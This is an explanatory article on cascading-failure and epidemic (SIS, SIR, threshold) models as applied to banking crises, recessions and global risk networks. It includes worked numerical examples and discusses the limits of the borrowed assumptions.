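# Cascading failure and epidemic models of societal and geopolitical risk

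## What a spreading model is and why it was applied to society

Cascading failure models and epidemic models are mathematical models of how problems spread. Engineers developed cascading failure models for machines that break down and return to service after repair, and epidemiologists developed epidemic models for people who catch a disease, pass it on and recover. Since the 2008 financial crisis, researchers have increasingly applied both to societies, to estimate how a failure in one bank, country or part of the world economy makes failures elsewhere more likely.

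The 2008 financial crisis is the usual example of a cascading failure. American house prices fell after peaking in 2006, and many borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. Banks around the world held securities whose value depended on those payments. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008, and lending between banks nearly stopped. Firms that could not borrow or sell cut jobs, and US unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009. In Europe, tax revenue fell just as governments were paying to rescue banks, and by the end of 2010 both Greece and Ireland had turned to other European states and the International Monetary Fund for emergency loans.

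To turn this story into a model, a modeller has to list the things that can fail, decide which of them can affect which, and estimate how fast. The modeller also has to allow for the possibility that one event in the chain did not cause the next. For example, Greek public debt was high before any American bank failed, and Greece might have run into trouble without Lehman.

### Nodes, links, states and rates

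The *nodes* of the model are the things that can fail, and a *link* is a channel through which one node's failure can affect another, such as a loan. Each node has a *state*, which in the simplest models is either working or failed. Each change of state has a *rate*. If a working node fails at a rate of 0.05 per month, it lasts 20 months on average. Its chance of failing within a month is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9 percent, and within a year 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 percent.

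When causes of failure act independently, their rates add. Suppose a bank fails on its own at a rate of 0.02 per month, and each failed bank that owes it money adds 0.03. With two failed debtors, its rate is 0.08 and its chance of failing that month is 7.7 percent, compared with 2.0 percent with none. A failure that happens without the influence of a failed neighbour is called *spontaneous activation*. The part of the rate added by failed neighbours is *contagion*, an effect of one node on another. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Researchers Model Global Risk Across Multiple Systems* (2015) compares the two to a car's engine failing and the car being hit by another. A *cascade* is a chain in which earlier failures cause later ones.

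All these calculations use only the present state of the nodes. This is the *Markov assumption*, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, which holds that what happens next depends on where things stand now and not on how they got there. For example, a light bulb with a constant failure rate is as likely to burn out next month after five years of use as when it was new. The assumption makes the model much easier to build, because fifty on-off nodes have 2^50 possible combinations of states, more than a quadrillion, and nobody could estimate a separate probability for every history that leads to each of them. But it also leaves the model without memory, so a bank that has just come through its third rescue gets the same probability of failure as one in the same present state that has never been in trouble.

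The rates are usually estimated by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values under which the observed data would have been most probable. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 flips. If its chance of heads is p, the probability of that particular sequence is p^7 × (1 − p)^3. This is 0.00098 for p = 0.5 and 0.00048 for p = 0.9, and it reaches its maximum of 0.0022 at p = 0.7, so 0.7 is the maximum likelihood estimate. A fair coin is still quite plausible, since it makes the data a little under half as probable as the best estimate does. The same reasoning applies to a node. If it was working at the start of 60 months and failed during 3 of them, the best estimate of its monthly chance of failure is 3 in 60. With long records these probabilities become extremely small, so statisticians work with their logarithms, which they can add up month by month.

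Maximum likelihood is harder to apply to a spreading model than to a coin, because the cause of a failure is usually hidden. Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, compare their model to house fires in a city, where some fires start in the house itself and others spread from a burning neighbour. A record of the dates shows when each house burned but not why. Maximum likelihood can still estimate the share of fires due to each cause, because houses next to a burning one will catch fire more often if fires spread. Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*, tested this on simulated cities whose true rates they had set. The typical error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the record's length, so halving the error required a record four times as long.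 The estimates for the two kinds of ignition were the least precise, since a value too high for one can offset a value too low for the other.

### Machines and microbes

According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), reliability theory, the older engineering side of this subject, began after the First World War, when engineers compared one-, two- and four-engine planes by accidents per hour of flight. In the same account, the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser explained the failures by showing that if a system works only when every part works, its reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. A missile with 100 parts that are each 99 percent reliable would therefore work 37 percent of the time.

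Lusser's law holds when parts fail independently. Much of the later financial and disaster risk analysis made the same assumption with less justification, and Lin and colleagues argue that it led analysts to systematically underestimate catastrophes. The other idea that modellers of society took from engineering is repair. In 1933 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin published a paper on the average length of machine stoppages (Khintchine, 1933, *Über die mittlere Dauer des Stillstandes von Maschinen*). Engineers later used models of machines that alternate between working and broken to decide when to replace worn-out equipment.

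The epidemic models in this field go back to two researchers in Edinburgh. Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, showed that an epidemic can end without running out of victims and without the germ weakening, which were the usual explanations. As the number of uninfected people falls, each sick person meets fewer of them, until the average patient recovers or dies before infecting even one more. This implies a threshold population density below which no epidemic can start. Slightly above it, the epidemic infects about twice the excess. If the threshold is 1,000 people per unit of area and 1,050 live there, about 100 fall ill and 950 escape infection. A small rise in density or infectiousness can therefore bring on a large outbreak with very little apparent cause, an idea that appealed to people who study crises.

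Their general theory let the chances of recovering, dying and infecting others vary with the time since a person fell ill. They also worked out the special case of constant rates, for the insight it gave, and compared it with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. The curve roughly followed the figures. They then listed the assumptions behind the comparison, including that every susceptible rat on the island was equally likely to catch the disease and that the rates stayed constant throughout each rat's illness. They wrote that none of the assumptions strictly held and that nobody should deduce the real values of the constants from the fit. The warning applies at least as much to models of societies, because a curve can fit the data even when the mechanism behind it is wrong.

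### The case made after 2008

The 1927 model was neglected for decades until Roy Anderson and Robert May revived it in 1979, according to MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model*. May, a zoologist who had also studied the stability of food webs, later joined Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England in arguing that banks should be studied in the same way. Their paper *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) observed that perhaps two-thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over recent decades consisted of claims on other parts of the financial system. Despite these growing links, regulators still set capital requirements by each bank's own chance of failing. Epidemiologists had long argued for concentrating prevention on "super-spreaders", the few people who infect many others. Haldane and May wanted the largest and best-connected banks to hold more capital for the same reason.

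In Haldane and May's model, the simplest way for one bank's failure to spread, through losses on loans between banks, is fairly weak. If a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 4 suddenly loses 8, its capital absorbs half the loss and its lenders bear the rest. If ten banks of the same size had lent to it equally, each loses 0.4, a tenth of its own capital, and survives. Haldane and May thought two other channels were more dangerous because their effects aren't diluted by being divided among lenders. A failing bank that sells its assets in a hurry pushes down their price, which makes every other holder poorer, and the price falls further as more banks fail. A bank that fears a shortage of cash also calls in its loans, which leads its borrowers to do the same.

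They also described how banks can fail together without contagion. In a simple example, there are five banks and five kinds of asset, and each asset has a 1 in 100 chance of a collapse big enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If every bank holds a different asset, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 10 billion. If every bank spreads its money evenly over all five assets, the chance that any given bank fails drops, by their formula, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 384 million. But because the banks now hold the same assets, if one fails they all do, so the chance that all five fail is 26 times higher than before. The asset losses are a *common cause*, an outside factor that makes several nodes fail together without any of them affecting another.

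In the same issue of *Nature*, the physicist Neil Johnson asked for rigorous statistical validation of such models before they were used to make policy. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* reports that he asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux was more supportive in that issue, calling it essential to use what was known about network structures. Johnson's demand seems fair, but it is hard to meet because global financial crises are rare, and a modeller may have only three or four to test a model against.

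The physicist Dirk Helbing made the broadest version of the case in *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013). He argued that people should stop treating many disasters as bad luck, because tightly connected systems can break down even without a shock from outside. Haldane and May were more cautious, noting that booms, recessions and other outside events had historically been the largest single source of banking trouble. One of Helbing's simulations puts 2,500 nodes on a grid with a few long-distance shortcuts. At each step a healthy node becomes infected spontaneously at a rate of 0.001 and from each infected neighbour at a rate of 0.08, and an infected node recovers at a rate of 0.4. To this ordinary epidemic model Helbing added a common budget. Each recovery costs 80 units, and every healthy node contributes one unit per step. These figures imply that once more than about 76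 nodes, 3 percent of the total, are ill at the same time, recoveries cost more than the healthy nodes contribute. The budget then drains, and when it is empty the infection spreads explosively.

### What a node can stand for

The nodes in Helbing's grid do not represent anything specific. Researchers applying such a model have to choose what a node represents, and the choice matters because the borrowed assumptions fit some kinds of node much better than others.

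Organisations are the easiest case to model. In Haldane and May's scheme, each node is a bank with assets (loans to other banks and everything else it owns) and liabilities (deposits and what it owes other banks), and it fails when its liabilities exceed its assets. The links between banks are debts with amounts and dates. Even so, Haldane and May pointed out that a bank has a more complicated internal structure than a species in a food web or a patient in an epidemic.

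Countries are harder to model because a government's default has a date, but a country can be in serious trouble for years without defaulting. Countries are also linked by trade, debt, alliances and migration all at once. Szymanski and colleagues mention an old case in which the nodes are whole societies: the people of Pitcairn and Henderson, two remote Pacific islands, died out after an environmental catastrophe on Mangareva, the distant island they traded with.

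Other models use whole categories of risk as nodes, such as "water supply crises". The best-known takes its list from the World Economic Forum, which surveys experts on global risks every year. Unlike a bank, a category is not a distinct thing in the world. Some region is nearly always short of water, so a researcher has to decide in which months that counts as a global crisis. The list also changes. The Forum named 50 risks in 2013 and 30 in 2017, and Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point*, note that "Unmanageable inflation or deflation" had meanwhile split into two. To follow the risks from year to year, Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network*, had to treat "Rising greenhouse gas emissions" and "Irremediable pollution" as variants of "Man-made environmental catastrophes".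 One advantage of categories is that many small events around the world can trigger them. Szymanski and colleagues argue that this hides any local pattern in timing and makes it reasonable to describe the timing as random. That argument is much weaker for a single bank or government.

### Five borrowed assumptions

In their simplest form, spreading models carry five assumptions over from machines and microbes to societies.

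1. A node is simply on or off. Reliability theory does not require this: Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Reliability theory* counts a gradual loss of the ability to operate as failure too. Szymanski and colleagues use two states while granting that the size and economic impact of a risk differ from one occurrence to the next. A mild recession and a depression can then be the same event.

2. Rates are fixed. When Szymanski's group published its model, he said in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's announcement that the separate probabilities of spontaneous activation and contagion were "quite static", so that experts had no need to reassess them every year. Two years later Niu and colleagues, with Szymanski among them, wrote that the probabilities change as new threats arise and governments build up resistance to old ones.

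3. Links carry causes. A loan passes on a loss whatever anyone thinks of it. A link between two categories of risk may record only that experts associate them, and a drought that brings on both a food crisis and a water crisis would make them look connected even if neither affected the other.

4. Nodes do not think ahead. A pump does not stop because it expects the next pump to break. Depositors do withdraw money because they expect a bank to fail, and their withdrawals can make it fail. Helbing himself complained that many risk models ignore how people change their behaviour in response to the state of the whole system.

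5. Everything can recover. A repaired machine goes back to work, and in the simplest epidemic models every patient gets well. Kermack and McKendrick at least allowed for deaths, which they counted together with recoveries as removals from the sick. Lehman Brothers never reopened as a bank, and Henderson Island is still uninhabited.

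## Failure with repair and infection with recovery

The simplest model of something that fails and recovers is an *alternating renewal process*, which has one node and no links. A pump, for example, runs until it breaks down, is repaired, and then runs again. According to Random's *Alternating Renewal Processes*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, the model rests on one assumption, that each pair of a working time and the repair time after it is independent of all the other pairs and follows the same probability distribution. The two times within a pair can be related, so a pump that has run for unusually long may take unusually long to fix. But every repair must make the pump as good as new, because otherwise its tenth working time would tend to be shorter than its first.

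### A single node

The share of time that the pump spends broken follows from counting cycles. Suppose its working times average 200 months and its repairs average 10. A hundred cycles then take about 21,000 months, and the pump is broken for about 1,000 of them, or 4.8 percent. Over many cycles the random variation averages out, so in the long run:

share of time failed = mean repair time / (mean working time + mean repair time)

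Huang's *STAT253/317 Lecture 17* proves the matching formula for working time by treating the working time in each cycle as a reward. The long-run reward per month is the average reward per cycle divided by the average cycle length, whether the pump was working or broken at the start.

The formula uses only the average durations, so it holds for any distributions with those averages. Suppose two pumps both work for 200 months on average. Every repair of pump A takes exactly 10 months. Nine in ten repairs of pump B take one month and the tenth takes 91, so the average is also 10. Both pumps are broken 4.8 percent of the time. But if an inspector arrives on a random day and finds the pump broken, the repair will take another 5 months on average for pump A and another 41 for pump B, because the inspector has very likely arrived during one of B's long repairs. Two kinds of crisis can therefore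 be equally common and still need very different forecasts of how much longer a crisis under way will last.

Assuming constant rates removes this freedom. If a working pump fails at a constant rate ε and a broken one returns to work at a constant rate δ, the pump works for 1/ε and stays broken for 1/δ on average, and the share of time it is broken is ε/(ε + δ). The process is then a memoryless two-state Markov chain, so with δ = 0.1 per month, a broken pump has 10 months left on average however long it has already been broken. Lin and colleagues describe the alternating renewal process in this form and built on it the cascading alternating renewal process (CARP), the model behind the global risk network. CARP therefore uses only the constant-rate case, although renewal processes in general allow others.

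Constant rates are a simplification. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of how robots could maintain computers in space, uses them for a first estimate of repair queues. It recommends following this with detailed simulation, because complex repairs have heavy-tailed durations, meaning that a few take far longer than the rest. A model of a single pump also leaves out contagion, which epidemic models include.

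### Infection with recovery

In the susceptible-infectious-susceptible (SIS) model, every node is either infected or *susceptible*, meaning healthy but able to catch the infection. An infected node infects each susceptible neighbour at spreading rate β and recovers at rate δ. It can be reinfected as soon as it recovers. Each infected neighbour adds the same amount β to a node's rate of infection, so the model doesn't fit a bank that can absorb one debtor's default but not two. Modelling that bank requires a threshold cascade, in which a node fails only once enough of its neighbours have failed.

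Recessions are a plausible social example of SIS, because a country that has just come out of one can soon fall into another. Suppose that each country in a large group trades with ten others and that a recession lasts ten months on average, so δ is 0.1 per month. (These numbers, like the other rates for countries below, are invented for illustration.) When few countries are in recession, each one that is pushes its ten partners into recession at a combined rate of 10β per month, and so causes about 100β new recessions before it recovers. If β is 0.005, each recession causes half a new one on average and the chain dies out, but if β is 0.02, each causes two and recessions spread. The threshold is β = 0.01, where each recession causes one more on average.

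With k neighbours instead of ten, each infected node causes kβ/δ infections at the start. Epidemiologists call this the *basic reproduction number*. The infection can sustain itself when this number exceeds 1, or equivalently when β/δ exceeds 1/k. The value 1/k is the *epidemic threshold* for a population in which every node has the same number of contacts.

Above the threshold the growth slows down by itself, because more and more of a country's partners are already in recession. Let x be the share of nodes infected. A susceptible node has kx infected neighbours on average, so new infections appear at a rate of βkx(1 − x), while recoveries happen at a rate of δx. The share infected changes at the rate

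dx/dt = βkx(1 − x) − δx

and it stops changing when x = 0 or when x = 1 − δ/(βk). With β = 0.02 the second value is 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 50 percent. Starting from a handful of cases, the number of recessions doubles about every seven months at first and then levels off with half the countries in recession at any time. They aren't always the same countries, since each one keeps recovering and relapsing. With β = 0.005, any initial wave of recessions eventually shrinks by half about every 14 months until none is left.

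### Networks with unequal contacts

Nodes in real networks rarely all have the same number of links, so the network's *largest eigenvalue*, rather than the average number of neighbours, determines the threshold. Eigenvalues can be found by assigning a number to every node, then replacing each number with the sum of the numbers on that node's neighbours. For some patterns of numbers, this step multiplies every number by the same factor, and that factor is an eigenvalue.

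For example, suppose one large economy trades with 100 small ones, which don't trade with one another. The large economy starts with a value of 10 and each small one with 1. Replacing each country's value with the sum of its partners' values gives the large economy 100 and each small one 10. Every value has grown tenfold, and the largest eigenvalue of this star-shaped network is 10. The largest eigenvalue is also 10 if every country has ten partners, because a value of 1 in every country becomes 10.

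The same sum over neighbours controls the early spread of an infection. While infections are rare, a node becomes infected at a rate β times the sum of its neighbours' chances of being infected, and it recovers at rate δ. If those chances follow the special pattern, the sum equals the eigenvalue times the node's own chance. The infection then grows if β times the eigenvalue exceeds δ, so the threshold for β/δ is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Zino and Cao (2021), in *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics*, trace the network version of SIS to a 1976 study of gonorrhoea by Ana Lajmanovich and James Yorke, in which the nodes were groups of people.

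The eigenvalue gives a threshold for β of 0.01 in the star, the same as in a network where every country has ten partners. Countries in the star have only two partners on average, and using that average instead would give a threshold of 0.05. The true threshold is lower because the large economy can catch a recession from any of 100 countries and pass it back to all of them.

The eigenvalue formula is exact for the equations above, which treat the spread as smooth and predictable. Van Mieghem and Cator (2012) explain in *Epidemics in networks with nodal self-infection and the epidemic threshold* that the formula gives only a lower bound on the threshold when infections and recoveries happen at random. The infection dies out quickly below this bound, but slightly above it, it may still fail to take hold in most of the network. *Delocalized Epidemics on Graphs* (2016) points out that the infection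 can persist for a long time in just a few nodes. Finding a society "above the threshold" by this formula therefore does not show that a general crisis is coming.

### One infection or many

In the susceptible-infectious-recovered (SIR) model, a node that recovers can't be infected again. Kermack and McKendrick described epidemics of this kind, which end once too few susceptible nodes are left.

The SIS and SIR models start out so similarly that a few months of early data would hardly be enough to tell them apart, but their outcomes are very different. With a reproduction number of 2 and everyone susceptible at the start, an SIS infection settles permanently at 50 percent of the population. An SIR infection passes in a single wave, which peaks with about 15 percent of the population infected at once and infects about 80 percent in total before it disappears.

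SIR suits shocks that leave a node protected or gone. A computer worm is an example, since a computer with the right security patch can't catch the same worm twice. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) describes how Caroline Hillairet and Olivier Lopez fitted an SIR model to WannaCry, the worm that locked files on computers around the world in 2017. Hillairet and Lopez used the population version, in which any computer can infect any other, and estimated its rates from attack data. Network versions would be more realistic, but Awiszus and colleagues note that researchers in cyber insurance had not yet calibrated one to real data, partly because nobody knew the exact network.

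SIS suits shocks that can return to the same place, such as recessions, shortages of cash at banks, droughts and strikes. Whether a shock can return often depends on how broadly the modeller defines it. A computer patched against WannaCry can't catch it again, but it can still catch other malware. A bank that has written off its bad mortgages can't lose that money again, though it can get into trouble for another reason. Models whose nodes are broad categories of risk therefore tend to need SIS, because another event in the same category is always possible.

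SIR also puts a bank that has gone out of business in the same compartment as a bank that has learned to keep more cash, because both stop passing on losses. This doesn't affect predictions of the number of new infections, but it makes the model useless for estimating the damage. Many real cases fall between the two models because protection wears off. In the simulated cities of Lin and colleagues, a house is working, burning or recovering. A recovering house can neither catch fire nor spread it, but once it is working again, it can burn again.

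### How an infection dies out by chance

An SIS infection above the threshold settles at a steady level only in an infinitely large population. In a finite one, all the infected nodes will eventually recover at about the same time without first infecting others, though how long this takes is uncertain. The network then stays clear for good because no node is left to spread the infection.

Van Mieghem (2020), in *Explosive phase transition in susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics*, compares an infection dying out to winning many games in a row at a casino. With m nodes infected, the infection disappears if the next m events are all recoveries. The chance of this falls sharply as m grows.

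Above the threshold, the size of the network therefore greatly affects how long recession persists. In a network of 11 countries that all trade with one another, each country has ten partners. If all 11 start in recession, with β = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, Van Mieghem's transition rates for a fully linked network imply that it takes about 18 years on average until none is in recession. With 51 countries and β reduced to 0.004, which keeps the reproduction number at 2, the average rises to about 19,000 years. Size matters much less below the threshold. With a reproduction number of one half, the average is about 40 months for 11 countries and 65 months for 51.

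In finite networks, the threshold appears as a change in how long the infection lasts. Zino and Cao report that below the threshold, the average time until the infection disappears grows at most with the logarithm of the number of nodes, while above it, that time grows exponentially with the number of nodes. A finite network has no exact threshold, however. Van Mieghem and Cator observe that its apparent position depends on how long a researcher watches, since every infection ends eventually. In networks of 10 or 20 nodes, the infection visibly dies out whatever the spreading rate, while networks of about 100 nodes show a clear transition.

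Many of the networks that social scientists study are small. The world has only a few dozen very large banks, and the G20 has 19 member countries besides its two regional unions. If a group of 11 countries has had no recession for five years, it may be below the threshold, or it may be above the threshold and the recessions died out by chance. In the second case, a single new recession could set off another wave.

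### Adding spontaneous failure

That new recession can't happen in the plain SIS model, where a network with no infected nodes stays uninfected. In the alternating renewal process, nodes fail on their own but never affect one another. Van Mieghem and Cator's ε-SIS model combines the two by letting every susceptible node also become infected spontaneously, at a rate ε. Alison Hill and colleagues had earlier used this kind of model for happiness, which they modelled as something that people can develop on their own or catch from friends. Van Mieghem and Cator mainly wanted an SIS model with a steady state worth studying, because in the plain version the only permanent state of a finite network is one without infection.

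A susceptible node with m infected neighbours now becomes infected at a rate of ε + βm. If β is zero, the nodes do not affect one another, and each is an alternating renewal process with constant rates, infected for a share ε/(ε + δ) of the time. If ε is zero, the model is plain SIS. Awiszus and colleagues mention a computer-network application where ε represents threats from outside the network. In a model of recessions, it could represent a harvest failure or a bad budget.

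To find the share of nodes infected when everyone has k neighbours, set new infections equal to recoveries:

(ε + βkx)(1 − x) = δx

Multiplying this out gives a quadratic equation:

βkx² + (δ + ε − βk)x − ε = 0

In this version of the earlier example, each country still has ten partners and δ = 0.1, but countries also fall into recession on their own at a rate of ε = 0.005 per month, or once every 200 months on average.

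- With no links, β is zero, the squared term disappears and x = 0.005/0.105, or 4.8 percent. This is the pump from the beginning of the section.
- With β = 0.005, the equation is 0.05x² + 0.055x − 0.005 = 0. Dividing by 0.05 gives x² + 1.1x − 0.1 = 0, so x = (−1.1 + √1.61)/2, or 8.4 percent.
- With β = 0.02, it is 0.2x² − 0.095x − 0.005 = 0, or x² − 0.475x − 0.025 = 0 after dividing by 0.2. Then x = (0.475 + √0.3256)/2, or 52 percent.

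The quadratic has a second solution each time, but it is negative and means nothing here.

In the middle case the spreading rate is half the threshold value, so contagion alone could not sustain recessions, but it still causes many of them. A healthy country falls into recession at a rate of 0.005 per month independently of its partners, and contagion from them adds 0.05 × 0.084, or 0.0042. Contagion therefore causes 46 percent of recessions. With β = 0.02 it causes 95 percent, and the average time between recessions is 9 months, compared with 200 months without links.

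The next table gives the percentage of countries in recession at additional spreading rates. The middle column uses a spontaneous rate a hundred times smaller.

| Spreading rate β | ε = 0 (plain SIS) | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.1 | 8.4 |
| 0.009 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| 0.010 (threshold) | 0 | 2.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.011 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 23.7 |
| 0.020 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 52.3 |

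Without spontaneous failure, the share infected is exactly zero up to the threshold and then rises abruptly. The bend is still easy to see with ε = 0.00005, but with ε = 0.005 it is gone, and a fifth of the countries are in recession at the threshold. In this model, the more often failures occur spontaneously, the less sense it makes to ask whether a society has crossed a tipping point. There is still a range of spreading rates over which small changes have large effects. Around β = 0.01, a 10 percent error in the spreading rate changes the share of countries in recession by three or four percentage points.

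The table also shows that the amount of contagion can't be inferred from the frequency of crises alone. An average of 8.4 percent of countries in recession could result from β = 0.005 and ε = 0.005, or from no contagion and a spontaneous rate of 0.0092. As with the house fires, the two cases could be distinguished only by the timing of the events.

Spontaneous failure also means that the network never stays clear for good. When all N nodes are clear, infections start at a rate of Nε, so the average wait for the next one is 1/(Nε), as *Cutoff for the logistic SIS epidemic model with self-infection* (2024) notes. For the 11 fully linked countries, a recession-free spell therefore lasts 18 months on average. With β = 0.02, all 11 are free of recession about 10 percent of the time, and the most common number in recession at once is six.

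Van Mieghem found that even an extremely small ε can matter in the long run. In a fully linked network of 100 nodes, he reduced the spontaneous infection rate to as little as 10^(−50) times the recovery rate. Above a certain spreading rate, the long-run share infected still jumped to about the level that the equal-contacts formula predicts, because an infection that takes hold lasts long enough to outweigh the wait for it. He concluded that the permanently healthy state of the plain SIS model is unlikely to exist in reality, where some background infection is always present. That seems right as a criticism of the model, but the calculation also shows that a long-run average can be of little use to a forecaster. If a recovery takes ten months, the first infection in this network would arrive after about 10^49 months, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10^12 months.

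A network can also look settled long before it reaches its final average level of infection. Van Mieghem and Wang report in *Time dependence of susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks with nodal self-infections* that when the self-infection rate ε is small, the average share of nodes infected typically levels off twice. A researcher whose data end on the first plateau could easily mistake it for the permanent state.

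### Where equal contacts mislead

The quadratic overestimates the share of countries in recession because it assumes that a node's neighbours are infected as often as nodes in general, whatever the node's own state. Infections cluster, because a country in recession has probably just caught it from a partner or passed it to one. Its partners are therefore in recession more often than average, and it has fewer left to infect. For the 11 fully linked countries with β = 0.02, the quadratic gives 52 percent in recession, while the exact share is 44 percent. The error is much smaller with β = 0.005, where the quadratic gives 8.4 percent and the exact share is 8.1 percent.

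Van Mieghem's formulas make the exact calculation easy because in a fully linked network only the number of infected nodes matters, not which ones they are. On other networks, the chance that one node is infected depends on the joint states of pairs, the pairs depend on triples, and so on. Awiszus and colleagues point out that the full set for N nodes has 2^N − 1 equations, or 2,047 for 11 nodes. *Effective dimensional reduction of complex systems based on tensor networks* (2024) adds that no exact steady state of the ε-SIS model is known for networks in general. Modellers can simulate the process many times or use a *mean-field* approximation, which cuts the chain of equations short by assuming that neighbours are independent. The quadratic is the simplest example of such an approximation.

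Bunching also raises the threshold. *Epidemic threshold for the SIS model on random networks* (2009) derived a threshold for SIS that lies above the mean-field value and below the threshold for SIR. The likely reason is that a newly infected node often can't infect the neighbour it caught the infection from. In SIS that neighbour may recover and be infected again, while in SIR it can't. The mean-field approximation therefore leads to too much caution, because real infections need a somewhat higher spreading rate than it implies.

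Unequal contacts can produce a much larger error, one that understates the risk. Suppose that 90 percent of countries have 5 trading partners and 10 percent have 55. The average is still 10. For networks whose links rearrange much faster than the infection spreads, Zino and Cao give a threshold for β/δ equal to the average number of neighbours divided by the average of its square. The average square is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 3,025, or 325, so the threshold is 10/325, about 0.031 instead of 0.1. With δ = 0.1, the critical spreading rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0031. A rate of 0.005, which was below the critical rate when every country had ten partners, is now well above it. The threshold depends on the square of the number of links because well-connected countries are both more likely to catch a recession and able to pass it to more others.

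In extreme cases, where a few hubs have a huge share of the links, this threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and any infection can then spread, however weak. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), whose survey in *Opinion Dynamics* covers the use of SIS and SIR for rumours and opinions, call the assumption that everyone is in contact with everyone "quite unrealistic". It also seems unrealistic for banks and trade, where a few large players dominate.

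Finally, once nodes infect one another, the distribution of the durations matters as well as their averages. If every infected node recovers after exactly 10 months but takes exactly 11 to infect a neighbour, the infection never spreads. If passing it on still takes 11 months on average but happens at a constant rate, an infected node has a 60 percent chance of infecting any given healthy neighbour before it recovers, so with ten healthy neighbours it infects six on average. *Non-Markovian Infection Spread Dramatically Alters the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Epidemic Threshold in Networks* (Van Mieghem and van de Bovenkamp, 2013) shows that dropping the constant infection rate can change the threshold dramatically. Two averages were enough to calculate the share of time an isolated pump spent broken, but a modeller who knows only the average time crises last and the average time they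 take to spread between banks or countries can't be sure which side of the threshold the system is on.

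## Cascades that need a threshold, an overload or a lost support

In the SIS model every infected neighbour counts equally, but many chains of failure work differently. A worker may join a strike only once half her colleagues have, a power line disconnects when it has to carry more than its limit, and a telephone exchange stops working when it loses power. Researchers call all of these cascading failures, but a measure that protects against one kind can make another worse.

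### Thresholds in a crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in (this is unrelated to the epidemic threshold). One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

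To find a riot's final size for any set of thresholds, let F(r) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of r or less. If a share r is rioting now, a share F(r) will be rioting at the next step, so the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually rises to six. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25.

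Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose that a city's people are divided equally among thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 percent, and that 100 of them gather at random. The probability that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0 is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. The probability that exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1 percent is another 14 percent. So just over half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

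This sensitivity depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds at the critical standard deviation of 12.2. With exact thresholds, nearly everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot died out in the rest. When people deviated from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time, crowds of 100 reliably reached a full riot within 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was reached and filled the gap. Crowds of ten remained hard to predict. Granovetter's warning therefore seems more relevant to a dozen governments than to a crowd of thousands.

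### Opposite advice about links

The sociologist Duncan Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, applied the idea to a network instead of a crowd. In his model, a node fails permanently once a given fraction of its neighbours have failed. Because the threshold is a fraction, each extra link a node has reduces the influence of its other neighbours.

A network of six banks is enough to show the consequence. In one version the banks form a ring and each has links to the two beside it. In the other, every bank has links to all five others. One bank fails. Under an infection rule, suppose each failed bank has a single one-in-three chance of bringing down each bank it has a link to. Under a threshold rule, suppose a bank fails once 40 percent of its neighbours have. (These numbers are invented, like those in the later examples about countries.)

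| | Ring | All linked |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rule, one bank fails first | 2.0 fail on average | 4.4 fail on average |
| Threshold rule, one bank fails first | all 6 fail | 1 fails |
| Threshold rule, two banks fail first | all 6 fail | all 6 fail |

Under the infection rule, the extra links raise the chance that all six banks fail from 2 percent to 41 percent, so a regulator should cut those links. Under the threshold rule, the same links prevent the collapse, because a bank with five neighbours loses only a fifth of them when one fails, while a bank in the ring loses half.

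The same contrast holds in large networks where nodes have similar numbers of links. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a threshold cascade is possible in these networks if the threshold fraction is below 1 divided by the average number of links, and an infection has to exceed that same value to spread. Adding links lowers the value, which makes it easier for infections to spread and harder for threshold cascades to occur.

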